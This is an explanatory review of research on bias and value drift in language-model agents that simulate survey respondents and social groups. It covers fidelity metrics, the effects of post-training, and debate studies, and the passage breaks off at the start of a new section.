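# Bias and value drift in simulated social agents built on language models: prompting, fine-tuning and the detection of collective harm

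## What is a simulated social agent, and when is one biased?

A simulated social agent is a language model instructed to act as one particular person. It may answer a survey in that person's place, hold a conversation, or interact with other agents in an artificial society. Researchers treat the text it produces as evidence about people. Survey designers can test a questionnaire on agents before paying for human respondents, and social scientists can study how an argument spreads through a population they could never assemble in one place. These simulations are cheap. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) ran a society of about 1,200 agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o for roughly $450.

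All of this depends on whether the agents answer as the people they stand for would. A language model acquires leanings in training, and these can show in any role a researcher gives it. For research purposes, an agent is biased when its answers differ systematically from those of the people it represents. In everyday use, bias means prejudice against a group, and the two meanings conflict surprisingly often.

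Two works published in 2023 started the practice. One of them, *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), had circulated as a preprint the year before. Argyle and colleagues wrote short first-person descriptions of thousands of real participants in US surveys and had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, answer in their place. They called the result a silicon sample. Language models are known to reproduce the prejudices of the internet text they learn from. Argyle and colleagues argued that these prejudices come from many different groups, and that a suitable description can bring out one group's attitudes instead of a blend. They called the degree to which this works "algorithmic fidelity". The shorter term "fidelity" now refers more generally to how closely simulated answers or actions match those of the real people.

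The other work was about behaviour over time. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) put 25 agents in a small town modelled on the game The Sims and gave one the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two days of game time, the agents passed invitations around, and five came to the party at the café.

Later studies mostly follow one of two patterns. In the survey pattern, each agent answers alone. For example, Choi (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, gave models the profiles of participants in three online surveys and had them respond to items of misinformation. In the society pattern, agents see what other agents say.

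### How an agent works

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Whatever an agent is to "know" about itself, its past and its neighbours has to be in the text that the model receives at that moment, so an ordinary computer program assembles this text afresh at every step:

1. The program takes the agent's persona, the description that tells the model whom to play.
2. It adds memory, meaning records or summaries of what happened to the agent earlier.
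3. It adds the present situation. In a debate this is the topic and everything the speakers have said so far.
4. It asks the model for the agent's next action, such as a reply, a vote or a walk to the shop.
5. It copies that action into the record of every agent who could have witnessed it, and moves on to the next agent.

Without the last step, there would only be a set of separate role-plays. *ValueFlow* (2026), a framework for tracing how values spread between agents, represents the whole process as a graph. Each point is a call to a model, and an arrow runs from one point to another whenever the first call's reply becomes part of the second call's input. A conversation of several rounds becomes a long chain of points, and a researcher can change one reply and trace the effects along the arrows.

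Personas vary widely in length and origin. Park and colleagues wrote a paragraph for each agent in their town, covering its job, family and opinions of the neighbours. Atif and colleagues built theirs from real respondents to the World Values Survey, a poll that covers dozens of countries. Each persona combined details such as the respondent's age, country, religion and work with a position on two value scales. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, the other from concern with survival and security to concern with self-expression. The researchers also randomly assigned each persona a communication style (more or less persuasive, more or less receptive).

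Memory needs more engineering, because a full record soon grows too long for the model's input. Park and colleagues stored every observation as a sentence and scored each one whenever the agent had to act. The score was the sum of three numbers between 0 and 1: how recently the program had last retrieved the memory, how important the model had rated it when it was new (brushing teeth low, a break-up high), and how closely its content related to the present situation. Only the top-scoring sentences went into the model's input. Two or three times a day, the program also had the model draw general conclusions from recent events and stored them with the observations. In Atif and colleagues' simpler design, a model wrote a structured summary after each conversation, covering the discussion, any change of stance, and the likely effect on the agent's values. The program put this summary into the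 input for all later conversations. In both designs the model writes part of the agent's past, so a leaning in the model can enter the memory and later be presented as the character's own experience.

Researchers measure an agent's attitude with a probe, a question they ask separately so that it doesn't disturb the conversation. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had Republican and Democratic agents debate subjects such as climate change. Before the debate and after every round, they asked each agent to rate how severe the problem was from 0 to 10. They kept the questions and answers out of the conversation history so that no rating could influence a later one.

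### The model underneath

**Base models.** A language model is first trained on a large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. This produces a base model, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Argyle and colleagues give the example that "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". A persona works the same way, because a description of a conservative farmer raises the probability of the answers that tend to follow such descriptions.

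A base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so developers put it through **post-training**. They train it on examples of good answers, then reward the kinds of answer that people or other models rate highly. This produces the helpful assistant that most users know, but it also gives the model a settled manner and opinions. Much of the bias in simulated people seems to come from this stage.

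**Prompting** changes an agent's behaviour through text alone and leaves the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged. The wording has to suit the kind of model. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave base models the opening of an interview transcript in which the participant says "I am a Democrat", followed by the survey question, and let the model continue as the participant. They instructed post-trained models to simulate a participant with that attribute. A prompt never covers everything, and the opinion an agent gives on a topic its persona doesn't mention is the model default. Taubenfeld and colleagues measured this default with an agent whose whole persona was "You are an American".

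**Fine-tuning** continues a model's training on chosen examples, which changes its weights. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used about 3,200 poll questions and 22 groups of Americans. For each group and question, they trained the model to bring its probability for each answer closer to the share of the group that chose it. The training penalty was largest where many people chose an answer to which the model gave a low probability. They describe prompting as determining what information the model gets, and fine-tuning as determining how the model uses it.

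Few research groups can afford to retrain all the weights of a large model, so most use low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA freezes the model's original weight matrices. The researcher adds two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, to a frozen matrix $W$ and trains only these, so that the model computes with $W + BA$ (up to a constant factor on $BA$). The rank is the shorter dimension of $B$ and $A$. Suh and colleagues used rank 8, which for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4 per cent. Taubenfeld and colleagues used a version of LoRA that also compresses the frozen weights, and shifted a model's political leaning in under ten minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

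### Three different errors

Suppose two agents have the persona of someone who thinks climate change is a minor problem, around 2 on the 0-to-10 scale. The first answers 6 both before and after an hour of debate. This is an instantiation failure, because the agent never expressed the assigned view. The second answers 2 before the debate and 6 after it. This is value drift, a change during interaction that researchers measure from the agent's own starting point.

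A study that looks only for drift would give the first agent a perfect score. It would also mark down an agent that started at 6 and came back to 3, even though that agent had moved closer to its persona. Atif and colleagues separated initial error from drift. They judged each agent's values in its first two conversations, then compared them with the persona and with the agent's full history. More than half of their personas were wrong at the start, while between 2 and 7 per cent drifted. In other settings, agents change more during interaction. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) found agents that dropped their assigned role and mirrored their conversation partner.

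The remaining error is visible only across a group of agents. If half of a population rates the problem at 2 and half at 8, a hundred agents who all answer 5 have the right average, but nobody in the population gave that answer. No single answer looks odd, and the answers need not change during the conversation. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat this lack of diversity as separate from bias and point out that a simulation can include many groups and still portray each one as a uniform stereotype. Answers then vary widely between groups but too little within them.

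The distinction affects which fix will work. Reminding an agent of its persona halfway through a debate might limit drift, but it cannot help an agent whose first answer already reflected the model's default view instead of the persona's.

### Two meanings of "debiasing"

Imagine a region about to vote on immigration quotas. A good survey finds that 30 per cent of voters are hostile to immigrants, and a research team builds 1,000 simulated voters to study the campaign.

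If 300 of the agents express hostility, and they match the hostile people in the real population by age, place and party, the simulation has high fidelity. It also produces a lot of hostile text about immigrants. A developer who judges models by whether they avoid prejudice would call it a failure, and would be right to if anyone reused the agents as chat companions or let them post on a real forum. So the developer "debiases" the agents until only 20 are hostile. The developer would count this as a great success, but the simulation now understates hostility by 28 percentage points, and any vote forecast based on it will be wrong.

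Anthis and colleagues define simulation bias as systematic inaccuracy about particular groups, which excludes the prejudices of the people under study. If English people hold a mistaken view of the French, an accurate simulation of English people has to reproduce that mistake without misrepresenting the English themselves. A simulation can also match the survey's total and still be biased. If all 300 hostile agents were old and rural, but the survey found hostility at every age and in every town, the simulation would misrepresent old rural people even though the total was right. Anthis and colleagues ask researchers to say whether each bias they discuss makes the simulation more or less accurate. That would clear up a good deal of confusion, since papers use "debiasing" to mean both correcting inaccuracies and removing prejudices.

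Post-training pushes a model's answers towards the developer's standard. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), a survey of simulation methods, describes the answers of post-trained models as sanitised, with too little of the real variety in attitudes and social prejudice. It counts this against using the models as stand-ins, particularly for marginalised groups. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, call the tendency benevolence bias and correct it by making the answers less kind, which is an improvement for research but would be a defect in a customer-service assistant.

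Fidelity is not always desirable, either. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models with US opinion polls in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* and note that a closer match to some groups may be undesirable, giving racist views as an example. The target can also be uncertain. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that people who answer surveys tend to present themselves well, so the true share of hostile voters may be above 30 per cent, and a simulation that matched the survey perfectly would repeat the understatement.

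### Measuring the distance from real answers

To check fidelity, researchers compare how often people and simulated agents choose each answer. The example in the table is a question with four ordered options, scored 0 to 3. The last column shows what an agent would produce by picking at random.

| | People | Model | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 0 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Option 1 | 30% | 70% | 25% |
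| Option 2 | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Option 3 | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Mean score | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Total variation from people | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Wasserstein distance from people | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wasserstein distance divided by 3 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The model looks excellent if we compare only the means, but 70 per cent of its answers are the same option, and none are at the top of the scale, where some people answered.

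Total variation is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. With $p_i$ and $q_i$ for the shares of people and model at option $i$,

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.40.$$

Total variation ignores how far apart the answers are on the response scale. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question that everybody answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and a model that always answers "not at all" both get a total variation of 1, the worst possible, though the first model's answer is closer to "a great deal".

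The Wasserstein distance counts the steps. To turn the people's answers into the model's, move 30 per cent of them one step, from option 0 to option 1, and 10 per cent two steps, from option 3 to option 1. The cost is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.50$. On an ordered scale the same number comes from the running totals $P_k$ and $Q_k$, the shares at or below each option:

$$W = \sum_k |P_k - Q_k| = |0.4-0.1| + |0.7-0.8| + |0.9-1.0| = 0.50.$$

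The largest possible value on four options is 3, which occurs when everyone has to move from one end of the scale to the other. Some researchers divide by this maximum to get a figure between 0 and 1, which here is 0.167.

Published figures follow several conventions, which give different numbers for the same model on the same question. Grief-Albert and colleagues do not divide the distance, and would report 0.50 for this example. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) scales the distance from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, which gives 0.167. Santurkar and colleagues subtract the divided distance from 1 and call the result alignment, which gives 0.833. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) adopts their formula.

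It is safer to compare each figure with what random choice would score in the same study. Grief-Albert and colleagues report a distance of 0.386 for a base model with seven billion weights, and Suh and colleagues report 0.173 for a prompted model of the same size, which at first sight is more than twice as good. But equal shares for every option would score 0.547 in the first study and 0.178 in the second. The first model removes nearly a third of the random-choice error, and the second hardly any of it. (Even this comparison is rough, because the two studies used different questions and groups.)

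By the same test, the model in the table does no better than random choice on Wasserstein distance and does worse on total variation. When Suh and colleagues resampled their own human respondents, the distance between the new sample and the original was 0.031. A simulation that reached that figure would be about as close to the public as one sample of the public is to another, so zero is not a realistic goal.

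## What biases do simulated people show, and what causes them?

Distance measures give the size of a simulation's error but not its direction. Studies report errors in opposite directions, but most of their results are compatible once we account for what each prompt contained and which differences the researchers measured. Some researchers find simulated people angrier and more partisan than real ones, while others find them too nice. Some studies find that simulated social groups are too similar to each other, and others find them too different.

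### Angry partisans and polite chatrooms

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, built agents from 1,186 real users of X, drawn from a collection of 21 million interactions about the 2024 US presidential election. Each agent replied to a tweet that its human counterpart had answered, so the researchers could compare the two replies. They tested six models, a small and a large one each from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, and gave each model two kinds of persona. The thin persona contained only a score for the user's political leaning, from −1 (Democratic) to +1 (Republican). The rich persona instead contained the user's name, bio and 30 past tweets. An automatic classifier labelled every reply as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral.

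With the thin persona, many agents failed to take the assigned side. DeepSeek's simulated Republicans wrote pro-Republican replies only about 45 per cent of the time. Adding the 30 tweets raised this to 95 per cent, but the share of neutral replies from agents simulating users in the political middle fell from 71 to 13 per cent. Real partisans don't make a partisan point in every tweet, and the agents run on the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models followed their users' politics more consistently than the users did.

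The agents also exaggerated the users' style. Only about 13 per cent of the human tweets contained an emoji and fewer than 4 per cent a hashtag, but Mistral's agents used them in over 49 per cent of their replies. DeepSeek's agents used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as the real users. A standard automatic scorer rated about 5 per cent of the human replies as toxic. Agents with thin personas rarely reached that level, while Google's models exceeded it when given the tweets. For nearly all the models, a typical reply was more toxic than most of the 30 tweets in its own prompt. The agents caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

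Some of this probably comes from the study's design. The prompt included only tweets about politics, which would make most people look more extreme than they are. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller tweet history might have given different results. The neutral group is also a little odd, since a user who praises each party half the time averages out as neutral without ever writing a neutral tweet.

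In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) found that language models over-represent professionals when they invent social roles. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek by putting agents into chatrooms, usually two to eight at a time, and giving each agent a role and each group a topic. Between 26.6 and 62.2 per cent of the characters the models invented were professionals such as engineers and teachers, compared with 10.4 per cent of the world's workforce. Farm workers and people in elementary occupations make up 40.2 per cent of the real workforce but made up at most 6.4 per cent of these characters.

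The agents' conversations were polite and repetitive. Successive messages were closer in meaning than in human chats, and the agents kept to the first subject that came up and used fewer words of disagreement. Their tone was also more positive, although OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came close to the human level. In a further test with one small Llama model, the tone became steadily more cheerful as the group grew from five members to 32. The human chats came from paid crowd workers making conversation with a stranger, a setting with little reason for hostility, which makes the agents' extra cheerfulness more striking. The figures on jobs matter less, because a researcher can assign occupations from a census.

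The two studies differ mainly in the strength of the cue. Nudo and colleagues' agents were also mild and often neutral when their prompts gave only a leaning. A post-trained model seems to be bland and agreeable by default, but to produce a caricature when the prompt contains vivid material. One simulated population could easily have both faults, with its activists too extreme and everyone else too agreeable.

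### Too alike within groups, too different between them

In this literature, "flattening" can mean that members of one group are too similar to each other or that the groups themselves are too similar. The evidence for uniformity within populations is strong. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study of digital twins, agents that each stand for one real person. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of 164 outcomes, and the correlation between the twins and the people they represented was at most about 0.2.

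For differences between groups, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured how much a person's group reveals about their answer. They gave four models (two Claude, two Llama) the demographic profiles of real respondents to the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. They then calculated, for humans and agents alike, the share of variation in the answers that group membership explains:

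$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{variation between groups} + \text{variation within groups}}.$$

Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 per cent among the simulated agents. For attitudes to gender roles, they explain about 10 per cent of the variation among real Americans and 60 to 69 per cent among the agents. Chen and colleagues conclude that models greatly overstate how much identity shapes attitudes, and so exaggerate the differences between groups. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models flatten those differences.

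I would not go quite that far

 on this measure alone, because $\eta^2$ also rises when people within a group become more alike. Suppose liberals average 4 and conservatives 6 on a ten-point scale, in two equally large groups with a standard deviation of 2. The variation between groups is 1, the variation within them is 4, and $\eta^2$ is 0.2. Now simulate both groups with the correct averages but a standard deviation of only 0.5. Then $\eta^2 = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$, although neither average has moved.

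Chen and colleagues also compared the share of each group at the high end of the scale, and found gaps two to four times too large. Uniformity could produce much of this as well. In the example, if answers follow a bell curve, it widens the gap in the share above 5 from 38 to 95 percentage points. Whatever the cause, a team using the simulation to find the group with the strongest attitude would have picked the wrong one in 50 to 72 per cent of cases.

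Other researchers do find that simulated groups are too similar. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) compared groups of people who disagree strongly, for instance over moral dilemmas, and found that simulated versions of these groups often gave very similar answers.

In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that the same models, given the same survey questions, exaggerated or understated differences between countries depending on the persona prompt. They measured how far each country's answers lay from the average of all countries, then divided the simulated distance by the human one, so that 100 per cent means differences of the right size. Personas that said only where the respondent was born and lived gave 184 to 501 per cent, while personas with many details of personality, beliefs and lifestyle gave 14 to 59 per cent.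 This may be because nationality determines every answer when it is the only information in the prompt, but has little influence when it is one detail among dozens.

Chae and colleagues drew the persona details from the same fixed list for every country, so their design caused part of the flattening of differences between countries. Their result still shows that ordinary fidelity scores can miss this flattening. The detailed personas had the smallest Wasserstein distance from the human answers in seven of eight comparisons, but they flattened those differences most in all eight. A researcher who chose a method by its distance score would usually have chosen the one that made countries most alike.

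A model can also get the size of the differences between groups right but their content wrong. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) summarises work by Wang and colleagues, who found that a model given a demographic identity more often reproduces what outsiders think of the group than what its members say about themselves, and that the problem is worst for marginalised groups.

### What post-training changes

Most of the agents described so far ran on post-trained models. To find out whether post-training causes their biases, researchers compare a base model with the assistant built from it. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made the largest such comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They scored each model by the probability it gave to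 the participants' actual responses.

Post-trained models did worse in almost every comparison. The average effect, measured by Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, so the average loss was slight, but it appeared consistently across model families, sizes and kinds of experiment. It was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. People make characteristic errors in reasoning tasks, and developers who reward correct answers train those errors away.

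The gap also grew across successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16. The base models became better at predicting people over those generations, so the decline comes from what developers now do after building the base model. The decline isn't inevitable, because fine-tuning on data from human experiments made one model, Centaur, better at predicting people, even on new tasks.

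Binz and colleagues then tested personas by adding a short interview before each transcript. The interview gave the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, and sometimes a diagnosis or questionnaire results. This barely changed prediction accuracy (by between −0.02 and 0.02). It didn't help even in developmental experiments, where age is known to matter. One possible reason is that a transcript already contains the participant's earlier responses, which may reveal more than their age does.

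Surveys offer a cleaner test because the model has only the persona to work from. Chen and colleagues compared their agents with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On the US survey, the table was right 58.9 per cent of the time, and the best model only tied with it. On the World Values Survey, agents giving a single answer were right 17 to 25 per cent of the time, against 38.8 per cent for the table. Personas can help reproduce a population's overall distribution of answers, as Argyle and colleagues found with GPT-3, but this is not evidence that each agent resembles the person it simulates.

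### Playing a person or describing a group

Researchers can get a distribution of opinion from a language model in two ways. In emulation, the model answers many times as an individual, and the researcher counts the answers. In estimation, the researcher asks the model what percentage of the group would choose each option. Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that confusion between these tasks explains much of the disagreement about whether simulation works.

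The study tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 Pew Research Center questions about economic issues, each with four ordered options. For emulation, the models answered in their own words and another model sorted the replies into the four options. The table gives the average undivided Wasserstein distance from the human answers for the general public and six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. A distribution with equal shares for all four options would score 0.582.

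| | Base, emulating | Post-trained, emulating | Base, estimating | Post-trained, estimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

The last row is the most informative. As a set of simulated individuals, the post-trained model is worse than equal shares. Asked for percentages, the same model gives the best result in the table. Ignorance of public opinion therefore can't explain its poor emulation, since the information is in the model and fails to shape the answers it gives in character. (The smallest pair is an exception to the advantage in estimation. Its two models are about equally bad at it, and on total variation the base model is slightly ahead.)

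Base models are also better at reproducing which groups are close and which are far apart, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, against 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained models. They shrink the differences between groups to about 70 per cent of the human size, while post-trained models roughly double them. These results all come from economic questions, on which Americans divide strongly by party, and the pattern may be different for other subjects.

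The distinction matters for reading SimBench, a benchmark of 20 datasets that Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, used to test 45 models. With $P$ for the human distribution, $Q$ for the model's and $U$ for equal shares, its score is in essence

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{TV(P,Q)}{TV(P,U)}\right),$$

so a perfect match scores 100, equal shares score 0, and a model with twice the error of equal shares scores −100. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 40.80. Ten models scored below zero.

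Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and found that the benefit of post-training depends on how much people disagree. They measured disagreement by entropy, scaled from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when all answers are equally common. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points where people nearly all agreed. The gain shrank almost in a straight line as disagreement grew, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 0.8 when people split about 76 to 24, so the losses are confined to fairly divided questions, which are often the ones social scientists care about.

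The comparison by Hu and colleagues probably overstates how well post-trained agents perform. They read the base models' answers from the probabilities of the options, but asked the post-trained models to estimate percentages, which is what those models do best. If the post-trained models had answered as one person at a time, post-training would probably have started to hurt earlier.

On SimBench, the leading models often predicted answers to questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies less accurately than a guess that gives every option an equal share. Developers train assistants to avoid such views. When Hu and colleagues asked models to simulate a particular group instead of the whole population, the score fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice, 5.0 for political groups and 1.2 for gender. These drops are probably near the upper end of what other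 questions would show, because the researchers had picked questions on which groups differ most.

### Does scale cure it?

In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models would solve the problem. They evaluated 85 small models that differed only in size and amount of training, then 35 larger base models with up to 70 billion weights. The models had to predict answers to the World Values Survey, choices in psychological experiments, and the 2019 answers of participants in a long-running American study, based on those participants' answers in earlier decades.

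On all three tasks, error fell steadily as computing power increased. In the controlled set, computing power alone accounted for 85 to 97 per cent of the variation in error. This is good evidence that simulation relies on skills models learn from ordinary text.

General ability, as measured by standard benchmarks, explained 60 per cent of the variation in how well models simulated Canadians, but only 8 per cent for Myanmar and 6 per cent for Pakistan. The link was weaker for places whose cities appear less often in the training text. Even so, error on Myanmar fell as computing power increased in the controlled set. Ziems and colleagues estimate that 83 times as much computing power would bring the error near zero, but they extend a straight line that would soon predict a negative error, so the downward trend is more credible than the estimate.

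Models showed little prospect of improving with scale on about a third of the psychological tasks, including studies of risk aversion and games in which the reward for one option carries information about the others. Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned models of different sizes on five of the weakest tasks, but the larger models still had no reliable advantage on four of them. Forecasts of individual lives improve with scale, but very slowly. The best model was right 65 per cent of the time, and the researchers estimate that reaching 70 per cent would take over 1,000 times as much computing power.

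All of these were base models, but most researchers run their agents on post-trained models, where the results are less encouraging. In Chen and colleagues' study, the median excess in $\eta^2$ on the World Values Survey was larger for the Llama model with 70 billion weights (0.136) than for the one with 8 billion (0.030). Larger post-trained models do score better on SimBench, but there they state percentages rather than answer as individuals. Extra reasoning before the answer brought no meaningful gain. So scale improves a model's information about people, but there is little sign so far that it makes post-trained agents vary as people do. Only the leading companies can check this on the most capable models, because they don't release the base versions.

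### Where the distortions come from

**Training text** is the simplest explanation. Bian and colleagues counted occupations in Google's collection of digitised books and found that professionals account for 52.2 per cent of the mentions and farm and elementary workers for 1.7 per cent. The characters that models invent are skewed in the same direction. Simulation quality is also linked to how often a region's cities appear in the training text, which fits this explanation. Both findings are correlations. More importantly, a base model and its post-trained version were trained on the same original text, so that text alone cannot explain why the post-trained version matches people less well. Training text is a better explanation for the absence of some groups from simulations than for the odd behaviour of the people who are simulated.

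**Loss of variety** covers much more. A common form of post-training rewards preferred answers while penalising the model for moving too far from its base version. The ideal result of this training is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's probability for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the base model is evenly split between two opinions, and raters like one slightly better, by 0.1. With $\beta = 10$, the favoured opinion gets 73 per cent of the answers. With $\beta = 50$ it gets 99.3 per cent. A slight preference among raters has become near-unanimity in the model.

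Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through the training stages of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish every intermediate version. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much these differed in meaning. In the reasoning version, training the model to imitate example answers removed 62 per cent of the base model's variety, and later stages changed little. In the ordinary assistant version, the same stage removed 38 per cent and training on preferred answers removed another 23 per cent. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety. Versions trained only by reinforcement learning, without example answers or preference data, kept 93 per cent. The examples for the reasoning version came from just two other models, and the researchers think such narrow data causes much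 of the loss. They did not test personas, but the loss was especially severe on questions about contested values.

Lost variety can also explain why groups look flattened in one study and caricatured in another. Suppose every simulated member of a group gives that group's most common answer. This exaggerates the difference between groups that lean opposite ways. If one group splits 60 to 40 in favour of a policy and another splits 60 to 40 against it, the gap in support grows from 20 percentage points to 100. If both groups lean the same way, with splits of 70 to 30 and 60 to 40 in favour, both become unanimous and the difference disappears.

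A loss of variety can't be the full explanation, though. If post-training only made a model favor its most probable answer more strongly, that answer would stay the same, and the model would predict people's actual responses at least as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that it predicted them less often. A loss of variety also doesn't explain why the answers become kinder. That requires a preference for certain content, and Bian and colleagues found one in two collections of human and machine ratings that developers use for post-training. The preferred answers were more positive in tone than the rejected ones.

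The most ambitious explanation is that the simulated person is **an assistant playing a part**. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Grief-Albert and colleagues apply this to simulated people. A post-trained model told to be a farmer may produce a helpful assistant's impression of a farmer, whereas a base model would continue a farmer's text. This would explain the stereotypes, the politeness, and the skill at estimation, since an assistant's job is to answer factual questions.

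Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the contrast in mathematical form. With $c$ for the conversation so far, $u$ for the next utterance and $z$ for the speaker's character and state of mind,

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz.$$

A base model in effect predicts a reply by weighting all the speakers who might have produced the conversation, and the context narrows the range. Researchers argue that post-training largely fixes the speaker's personality, whatever the context. They had seven pairs of base and post-trained models continue real conversations from five collections. The base models assigned human replies about the same probability as their own, while the post-trained models assigned their own replies high probability and human replies much lower probability. This result fits the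 explanation that post-training fixes an assistant personality, but it fits a general loss of variety equally well. Base models also sometimes wander off the subject or lose track of what the speaker wanted.

Better evidence comes from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in these activations that affects how readily the model takes on other characters. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the corresponding direction for users. They had a model reflect on 720 conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant, and subtracted the average activations of one role from those of the other. The resulting direction pointed modestly away from most assistant traits, such as being cooperative and accommodating.

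When Jeong and colleagues added this direction to the activations of a Qwen model, its messages became shorter and more casual, and their rating for likeness to real users rose from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5. The assistant's manner therefore has an internal counterpart that influences behaviour. But in simulated maths lessons, agents modified this way exaggerated the behaviour described in their personas by 17.9 percentage points compared with real students. The general "user" manner could also mask the individual profile, so that the agents resembled a stereotype of a user more than any particular one.

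Post-training can damage a model's ability to represent a view as well as its tendency to express it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism. As training went on, the favoured side became the default, and the models increasingly failed to take the other side when told to. In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which of two answers expressed the opposing view, so refusal accounts for only a small share of them. Further training solely on recognising the two views restored much of the ability to take either side, but left the new default mostly in place. The experiment was more one-sided than most real post-training, which mixes many aims.

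## Do agents' values drift, or are they wrong from the start?

Most of the agents described so far gave a single answer or wrote a single reply. In longer conversations, instantiation failure and value drift can both leave an agent with the wrong views, and simple subtraction separates them. Let $a$ be the position that the persona assigns to an agent, $e_0$ the first position the agent expresses, and $e_t$ the position it expresses at a later time $t$. Then

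$$\text{instantiation error} = e_0 - a, \qquad \text{drift} = e_t - e_0,$$

and the two add up to the total error, $e_t - a$.

Suppose a persona puts an agent at 2 on a 0-to-10 scale. The agent rates itself 3 before a debate, 6 after the first round and 7 at the end. Its instantiation error is 3 − 2 = 1, its drift is 7 − 3 = 4, and its total error is 5. How the total divides between the two depends on when the researcher measures $e_0$, and researchers have measured it at different moments.

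### The debates that raised the question

Taubenfeld and colleagues had a language model write 40 Republican and 40 Democratic life stories. Each story drew on the character's views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, the most divisive issues in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey. A Republican agent, a Democratic agent and the default agent (told only that it was an American) took turns speaking about one of these issues. The researchers ran every debate 40 times with different characters and averaged the agents' 0-to-10 ratings.

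The default agent barely moved, while the partisan agents moved towards it. On climate change, racism and gun violence, the default agent leaned towards the Democrats, and the Republican agents gave up much of their position. On illegal immigration, it stood between the parties, and both sides moved towards the middle. The agents' positions changed most in the first round, when each agent had spoken only once, and changed little after the third.

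The partisans still shifted in the same direction when Taubenfeld and colleagues removed the default agent, so its arguments alone don't explain the shift. Republican agents became more moderate even when they talked only to other Republicans. People tend to do the opposite. In an experiment in England that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite, like-minded groups of Labour or Conservative supporters became more polarised after discussing government policy (Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley, 2023). The best evidence that the model's own leaning causes the shift is that fine-tuning the model towards Republican views moved the debaters towards those views too, with their personas unchanged.

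The study could only measure drift. Its personas described political views in words, so there was no assigned number to compare with the first rating to measure an agent's initial error.

### Persuasion or a pull towards the default?

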